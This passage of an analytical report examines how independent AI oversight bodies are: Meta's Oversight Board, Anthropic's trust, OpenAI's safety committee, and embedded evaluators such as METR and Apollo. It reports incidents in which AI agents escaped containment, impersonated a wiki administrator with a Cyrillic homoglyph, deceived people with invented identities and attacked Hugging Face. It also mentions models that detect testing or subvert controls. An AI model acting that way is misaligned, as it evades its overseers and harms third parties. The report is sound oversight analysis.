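The board kept criticising Meta after the cuts. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported on 5 June, about a week after the new funding, that the board saw "serious questions" about whether Meta gave users due process when banning their accounts.

In October 2026 Meta removed an Instagram account belonging to No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, shortly before the midterm elections. In Brazil it restricted President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's advertising accounts during the country's election. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reported that Meta blamed technical glitches.

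The Oversight Board's co-chairs issued a statement on 20 October, without waiting for a case, criticising "recurring enforcement failures" in Meta's work on elections (Oversight Board, 2026). They asked why Meta's systems for preventing mistakes had missed the No Kings account, and why the account wasn't in a programme that guarantees human review for important users. They also pointed out that after Brazil's 2022 election the board had asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work succeeds, which Meta still hadn't done four years after that election.

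The board has continued to examine account bans. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026), published on 2 December, announces a case about an Instagram account that Meta had disabled. The account's profile picture showed Romanian fascist and authoritarian leaders, and its name contained a racial slur.

It is encouraging that the October statement came from the co-chairs, the members most involved with the budget. But Meta had recently committed money through 2028, so the next funding decision may have been two years away. If the board feels the kind of pressure that Pennsylvania's judges seemed to feel before elections, it should show up in 2027 and 2028, as the board and Meta negotiate what happens after 2028.

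### Secure members on an insecure board

On the favourable reading of this record, the Oversight Board is the best-protected advisory body that any technology company has set up. Its members choose their successors and can expect renewal, and Meta can't dismiss them, edit their criticism or take back their money. They have used this freedom to criticise Meta's policies and its handling of elections, including in a year when Meta was cutting their funds.

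On an unfavourable reading, the board exists for as long as Meta wants it to. Meta decides whether to add money, which policies to ask it about and who serves as a trustee, and Meta can let the board shrink without breaking any rule.

Both readings are largely right, because the structure protects individual members well but the board as a whole badly. Meta can't single out the member who wrote a dissent, but it can end the whole board's funding, and members who care about the board's survival may hold back for that reason. The European Court of Human Rights has a milder form of the same weakness.

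Meta could fix part of this at no cost. The trust agreement lets it permanently give up any of its powers in writing, and it could start with the power to make trustees resign without cause. The trustees would then be freer to defend the board, though they would still have to ask Meta for money.

Another option is to find other clients. Platformer reported discussion of a break with Meta, in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. The trust's stated purpose already covers other platforms, but under the 2023 agreement the trustees would need Meta's consent to form a new company. They would also need customers, and Carozza wrote in May 2026 that Meta has accepted a level of public scrutiny that "other companies have not yet embraced".

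## Trusts, committees and councils set up by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic went further than Meta by letting a trust choose most of its directors. OpenAI gave a committee of its nonprofit parent the power to stop the release of a model. OpenAI also has a council of well-being experts who can only advise. The formal powers of these bodies matter a great deal when managers disagree with them, but in 2023 OpenAI's staff undid a decision that the board had the authority to make.

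### The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original design, in which five trustees would elect a growing number of the company's directors and eventually a majority. The trustees would have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would lose no money on shares if they pushed to delay a profitable model. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust", which means the trustees serve a stated aim rather than a list of beneficiaries. That aim is to make sure Anthropic balances profit against its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

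Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Such short terms would normally put strong pressure on trustees to please management, but management can't openly refuse to renew a critic because the other trustees hold the vote. Management still has some part in the process. Anthropic has said that trustees select new members "in consultation with Anthropic", which could mean anything from being told of the choice to having an informal veto.

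Anthropic can also offer a trustee a job. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no sign that he was lenient as a trustee, but his colleagues now know that Anthropic may hire trustees for senior posts, and they could be tempted to go easy on the company in the hope of a job. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg face a similar temptation, because a government can reward a loyal judge after their single term. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for a few years after they leave the trust would remove the temptation, though it might put off some good candidates.

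By late October 2026, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was the only one of the original five trustees who remained. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other three trustees were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. All four trustees have other careers and established reputations, so they would probably lose little by annoying Anthropic.

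### What the trust can do, and what it has done

The trust owns one special share, called Class T. This share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. The share carries no right to profits and no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy. Anthropic has to notify them in advance of certain major actions, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as an example. Notice doesn't let the trustees block an action. If they thought a planned release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors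 to stop it, or replace some of the directors they had elected and hope that the new ones would stop it.

Anthropic designed the trust for slower problems. It expected the trustees to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks. Choosing directors is a sensible way to do that, though it would work poorly for stopping a release planned for next week.

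Anthropic's trust has mainly appointed people from business to the company's board. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. In April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

The trust's majority lasted about a month. Jay Kreps, another of its appointees, resigned in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. According to loops, the company charter in force at the beginning of October normally allowed the chief executive to break a tie. The trust still hadn't filled Kreps's seat in late October, so it went at least five months without the majority it was entitled to.

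Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's appointments support this view, since none of the three remaining directors it chose made a career in AI safety. The case for them is that people who have run large companies know how to question a chief executive and don't need Anthropic's approval to find work. But they would still have to recognise a dangerous technical decision when managers presented one to them.

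The trustees can also comment in public. Anthropic's first annual *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. This gives readers a view from outside management, although the company publishes it.

### The seventh seat on Anthropic's board

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the sale, the company planned a second special share, Class F, for a firm owned by its seven founders. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose.

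The trust does not fully control its four board seats. One of the four directors is "designated", according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. A committee of Anthropic's board can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat and put the matter to a vote of the company's employees. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove the designated director without alleging misconduct.

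In a serious dispute, the trust could therefore count on choosing three directors and the founders three, while employees could decide who held the seventh seat. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This tally assumes that directors side with whoever chose them, which they don't have to do. A majority of the founders also has to agree, or their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's.

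Employees are a reasonable check on five trustees who might be wrong, and they know the models far better. But many employees of technology companies own shares, and a long delay to a product could cost them a lot of money. Anthropic kept its trustees free of that conflict of interest, but it gave employees, who may well have it, the final say over the seat that could decide a dispute.

The balance between the founders and the trust will change as founders leave. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company. The trust's share has no expiry date.

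### Undisclosed terms

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust. Anthropic's original description included "failsafe" provisions that would let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and argued that few people get such a structure right the first time.

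*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders dislike. In early October 2026, loops complained that the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were not public, and that the voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also complained about undisclosed terms. Both complaints came before the public filing of 26 October, which describes the new classes of shares.

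Outsiders can't tell how secure the trustees are without knowing what percentage of shareholder votes could dissolve the trust and how Anthropic counts those votes. As a hypothetical example, suppose that dissolving the trust took 75% of all shareholder votes, including those from the founders' special share. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 24.9%, or about half of the remaining votes, and nobody could dissolve the trust without them. But if each class of shares had to agree separately, public shareholders could block the dissolution even if every founder wanted it.

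### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee can act directly on a release. In October 2025 OpenAI finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a legal duty to consider a public mission. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, oversees it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, had examined the plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) reports that they obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The statement still opposes the outcome but calls it much better than the original plan.

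Several concessions concern the Safety and Security Committee. The agreement published by the California Department of Justice (2025) makes it a committee of the nonprofit, not the company. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety and security decisions, and California's attorney general must receive the contract and any important changes to it. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even one that would otherwise be allowed, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against OpenAI's earlier plan.

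The committee has four members. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Decoder, when he became chair in 2024 the other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

Some committee members may also sit on the board of the company they oversee. California's agreement bars only the committee's chair from doing so. Delaware's terms, summarised in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), gave the nonprofit a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the company's board. The second need not belong to the committee, so three of its four members could still serve on both boards. They might approve a sales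 plan that relies on a new model and then have to decide whether that model is safe enough.

The agreements reduce this conflict by requiring company directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they make safety decisions. They also give the committee outside backing that Axon's ethics board lacked, because OpenAI can't weaken the contract without telling a state government.

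The committee is not publicly known to have blocked any release. Managers may have fixed problems before it had to act, or it may have been too lenient. Whitmer thinks the power to block releases is real but worries that the members may lack the "intestinal fortitude" to use it. The worry is reasonable, because halting a major product would be expensive and very public, and the members would have to impose the decision on colleagues they work with regularly.

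### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI's third body, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, has no such power. The company introduced the council's eight members, who are researchers and other experts, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company assembled the group to advise it, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays the members, or how much. The company was at least open about who would decide, writing in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

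The council's first known conflict with the company was over a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the plan on X hours after OpenAI introduced the council, without warning his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

All eight council members reportedly opposed ChatGPT's adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says they warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly get access. One member, citing people who had killed themselves after growing attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The concern about minors had some basis, since OpenAI's age check at one point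 mistook under-age users for adults about 12% of the time.

OpenAI kept working on adult mode. In early March 2026 it postponed the launch indefinitely, saying it wanted to concentrate on other products and also citing internal concerns and technical problems. It said the feature was still coming. The council may have contributed to the internal concerns, but OpenAI already had enough reason to wait because it had other products to finish and its age check was faulty.

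The public learned of the OpenAI council's objections from a newspaper, not the council. If the council had a right to publish, as Axon's board did on Taser drones, its eight experts could explain a unanimous warning themselves, and readers wouldn't have to judge their reasoning by one memorable phrase.

### If managers want to go ahead anyway

Suppose managers at each company plan to release a model next week and the oversight body thinks it is dangerous.

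| Body | What it can do itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Object, or replace directors it elected | Directors willing to stop the release in time |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Refuse approval | Accurate information about the model, and a company that obeys |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Warn managers | Managers who change their minds |

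On paper, only OpenAI's committee can stop the release. But it first has to learn of the danger, and in 2024 it relied on senior managers to brief it on the safety tests of major models. Managers who wanted a quick approval could present the results favourably. The outside evaluators who have worked inside OpenAI since 2026 give the committee another source of information, because they can appeal to it.

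OpenAI could give the well-being council a similar route by letting it refer a unanimous objection to the committee. The committee's remit includes everyday harms as well as catastrophes, and Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues". The council would remain advisory, but managers could no longer dismiss its warning on their own.

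### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power than any of these bodies. It controlled the for-profit company outright, and neither employees nor investors such as Microsoft could vote its directors out. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed him. According to Fortune (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Investors also pressed for his return. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back four days after his dismissal and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

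The two sides still disagree about why the board acted. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. By her account, the directors could not oversee a chief executive whose word they couldn't trust.

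The board that took over after Altman's return hired a law firm to investigate. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the company's finances. It concluded that the old board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also criticised the directors for acting without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman said he should have handled a dispute with one former director with more grace.

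The new board was hardly neutral, and OpenAI published only a summary. But the two accounts are compatible on the main point, that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them. Toner's complaint about safety processes also shows why trust and safety are hard to separate, since a board that relies on the chief executive for information can't judge a model's safety if it doubts him.

The directors could legally have refused to take Altman back, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff while its former employees built the same technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together, as Axon's advisors had done, but they used the threat against the overseers and would have taken far more of the company's expertise with them.

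The board gave staff little explanation, and employees with a stake in the company had money at risk. If the board had prepared and published specific examples of what it objected to, more employees might have hesitated to sign.

The revolt can also be defended, because a board that nobody can remove may be wrong. The law professor Jesse Fried compared OpenAI's old structure with the independent board that Unilever accepted when it bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. That board's members could do "whatever they wanted", he told Fortune, however much it hurt Unilever, and he called the arrangement "ill-considered". Anthropic gives employees a vote on one director, which provides a formal way to settle some disputes of this kind, but its staff could still threaten to leave over any other decision.

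OpenAI's committee may find it easier to use its power than the old board did. Employees are less likely to resign over a delayed model than over suddenly losing their chief executive, and the committee could support its decision with test results. D'Angelo, who was on the committee when Kolter became chair, was one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and the only one of them to keep his seat.

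## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2023, OpenAI's board had to rely on what its chief executive told it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some outsiders examine the companies directly. These embedded evaluators work inside a lab, with access to its internal systems and staff.

Most of the outside evaluators come from two nonprofits, METR and Transluce, and two companies, Apollo Research and Goodfire. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, and Transluce investigates how models behave. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

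### What tests of finished models miss

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly in the weeks before its release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4, letting outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models. The evaluators learn how the model behaves in the tests they have time to run, and whatever else the company decides to tell them.

METR's June 2026 test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 shows that an outside evaluation can leave the limits of a model's abilities unknown. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve, so the tasks were too easy to show the limit of what it could do. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on "a small amount" of extra evidence from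 Anthropic, and said that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from the company.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that more time with the finished model would not have been enough. A company often uses a model internally long before releasing it, and a model with the wrong aims could do damage during that time, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's practices, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

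Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument. But several incidents in 2026 gave others reason to agree with it.

### Escaped agents and public promises

By early September there had been three major incidents in which AI agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them and did things nobody had authorised. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while solving tasks together. They posed as one of its administrators by replacing a letter in the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In another, agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute deceived people using invented human identities.

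OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Apollo argues that testing the final model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

The wiki incident is the most relevant to independence. OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without telling the public. An outsider who could read the company's incident records and was free to publish might have shortened that delay.

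In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei wanted every frontier lab to do the same, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

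Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details of the Hugging Face attack shook the field.

Both companies also pledged, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. This commitment is weaker than what Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could work with evaluators without letting any of them work inside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that OpenAI's November announcement of its programme cited the Accord but not Altman's pledge of 12 September. He thought the programme plausibly met the Accord's commitment but clearly fell short of Altman's pledge.

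### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬 (2026) writes in a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

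Anthropic can't veto METR's reports (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). It may redact some information before publication, but only in categories fixed in advance, and METR may criticise the redactions in public.

Anthropic defends this arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help criminals, and some, such as details of computing power and training, would help competitors. Evaluators can see the secret material and share their conclusions with the public. The public then has to trust METR, which is better than trusting Anthropic only if METR is free to disagree with Anthropic.

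Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. It has held early discussions with Hugging Face, one victim of an escaped agent, and an agreement would put Hugging Face in a position to inspect a lab.

Gyges thinks the comparison with bank supervisors is badly wrong, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges is right about METR's legal position, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor but METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Ending the invitation would still do Anthropic some harm, because Amodei made the promise publicly and METR would presumably say why it had left.

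### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations has a question of its own:

- **Apollo Research** is examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Six of its staff have four months for this.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
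- **Transluce** is reviewing whether the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training.

Goodfire differs from the other evaluators because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent. But the owners of any small evaluator now know that a friendly lab might pay far more to buy it than any fee described in the earlier sections.

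### What Transluce agreed to

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's pilot in unusual detail. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They also get selected tests, many records of earlier test runs, and the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before answering). Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused.

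Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks. Each team member needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds, but a company could probably cite confidentiality to keep out a harsh critic.

OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the removals seriously affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about internal-only models. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit and can halt a release. The committee also receives the unredacted report.

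Suppose Transluce finds that an internal-only model often deceives its users and that OpenAI's tests miss this. The committee will see the result and has the power to act on it, which is better than a report that reaches only the managers who ran the tests. But the public won't see the result, at least while the model stays internal. If the committee reads the finding and does nothing, outsiders will have no way of knowing that the finding existed.

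The restriction covers internal-only models, which Apollo gives as a reason for moving evaluators inside the labs. If a lab kept its most dangerous model for internal use, these terms would also keep findings about that model out of the press.

Transluce has no fee to lose, but it still faces some pressure to secure a renewal. The two organisations intend to carry out a fuller assessment early in 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates for the second.

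| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with a promise of ongoing access | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | Six people, four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models and selected tests | Selected models, training records and staff |
| What the lab can keep out of the report | Information in categories fixed in advance | Non-public information, and everything on internal-only models | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI won't confirm |
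| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Can criticise the redactions | Can list refused requests and say if limits affected its conclusions | Can explain how limits affect its conclusions |

### METR's first report from inside Anthropic

The first real test of these arrangements came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because a company whose models do much of the work of building better models could make progress faster than anyone can check it.

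METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

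METR published its main conclusions freely, and AP (2026) reported the doubling the same day. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

The aim of the redactions is defensible. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up research, publishing it would help other labs speed up too, which is roughly what METR is worried about. But the redactions also prevent anyone else from checking METR's reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have read the same evidence differently, but can only accept or reject METR's reading.

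Readers could learn something from even the redacted report that they couldn't have learned from Anthropic. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

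Anthropic's public statement, though not false, left out how close the estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. An outsider with only the public version could not have spotted either omission.

### Whether the October terms applied

The redaction right in METR's November report was broader than the one Anthropic had described three weeks earlier, in October. Anthropic had spoken of categories fixed in advance, but the right in the report covers "any non-public information", which is almost everything an embedded evaluator learns.

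METR had started work two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, so an older agreement may have governed the assessment, which could explain the difference. The broader right resembles METR's earlier practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

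Anthropic could still have applied the narrower terms to a report published after it announced them, though doing so might not have changed much. Secrets that would help competitors are an obvious category to include, and Anthropic could have used that category to remove many of the same passages, because narrow categories don't protect an evaluator if the company interprets them broadly.

The one protection that did match allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. Without this, readers would have seen a report with thin evidence and might have blamed METR.

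### METR's record of unwelcome findings

METR's reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports give a longer record to judge it by. In the first review, in October 2025, METR thought the company's redactions were justified on balance. METR (2026) was much more critical, writing in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the main problems was a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

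Three months later, Anthropic still let METR begin assessing the company's research speed, and in October it widened the team's access. This is better evidence of independence in practice than any clause in an agreement, though Anthropic was also under public pressure to let in an outside evaluator, and METR was the obvious choice.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out alongside the November assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

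METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning, wording and interpretation of a threshold, but it has agreed that the risk was low, and it may well be right. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR recommended that Anthropic withdraw a model earning billions.

Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the job. The equivalent of two and a half staff for eleven weeks is about 28 weeks of one person's work. That is enough to study one question well, but not nearly enough to check whether a large company follows all its safety practices and reports its incidents, which is what Amodei had promised. Six staff working there all year could check more.

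### Apollo's complaint and OpenAI's case

Apollo has more staff time at OpenAI than METR had for its first assessment at Anthropic, but it has complained about limited access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI had confined the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

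Apollo Research signed anyway, and there is a reasonable case for doing so. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of the deal. Apollo used that right within three weeks of the announcement, while its staff still depended on OpenAI for everything they needed. If it had refused the terms, it would have known less about OpenAI and had less to criticise. The risk is that a company can advertise six evaluators from a respected organisation, and few of its customers will read what the evaluators wrote about their access.

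Apollo's terms for talking to employees are stricter than those for documents. NPR reports that Apollo may talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it (called attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

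Attestation is a sensible way to keep mistakes and stray remarks out of published findings, since an engineer may be wrong about another team's work. But the rule gives the least protection to the most valuable tips, which come from a single employee who knows about a problem that left no record an outsider could find. If OpenAI declined to confirm such a tip, Apollo would have to write that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, without saying what the statement was.

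Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Both limits matter because colleagues "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI defended the programme. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the evaluators have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for the safety claims in question. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

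Security is another reason to start small. METR disclosed in the publication list of its *Updates* that it had two notable security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Every outsider with employee-level access gives attackers another way in, and a nonprofit may find it harder than a large lab to keep them out.

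That would justify making evaluators work on company devices in company offices, as both labs do. It is a weaker reason for denying them access to Slack, because they could read it on those devices. OpenAI's best defence is that this is a first phase, and the follow-up with Transluce in 2027 will show whether it meant that.

Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible evaluators, but wanted people to be clear that it hadn't done what Altman promised. Transluce agrees on the second point, writing that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

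### AEF-1, a minimum standard

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a general standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1. It sets minimum operating conditions for evaluators' access, independence and transparency, and evaluators are free to negotiate for more.

Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare an assessment at Anthropic with one at OpenAI without piecing the terms together from announcements, interviews and complaints. Evaluators could also refuse a bad offer by pointing to a published minimum, which is easier than arguing from their own preferences.

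The standard is voluntary, and evaluators badly want access. There are so few frontier labs to study that an evaluator that insists on good conditions may lose the work to one that doesn't. Apollo accepted terms below its own standard, which shows how strong this pressure is even for an organisation willing to say so publicly.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR and Apollo have opposite policies on funding. METR relies on donations, has never accepted funding from an AI company, and refuses donations from people who work at frontier labs. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments in six months. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office.

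No lab can therefore cut METR's budget. METR accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, including for its work at Anthropic, but with $71 million in commitments it could probably pay for much of this itself. Only the labs can give it access to their unreleased models and internal records, so withdrawing that access is now the main threat a lab can make.

Apollo normally asks the organisations it evaluates to pay a fair market price. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into a proper industry, like others in which experts are paid for their work. It sets some limits:

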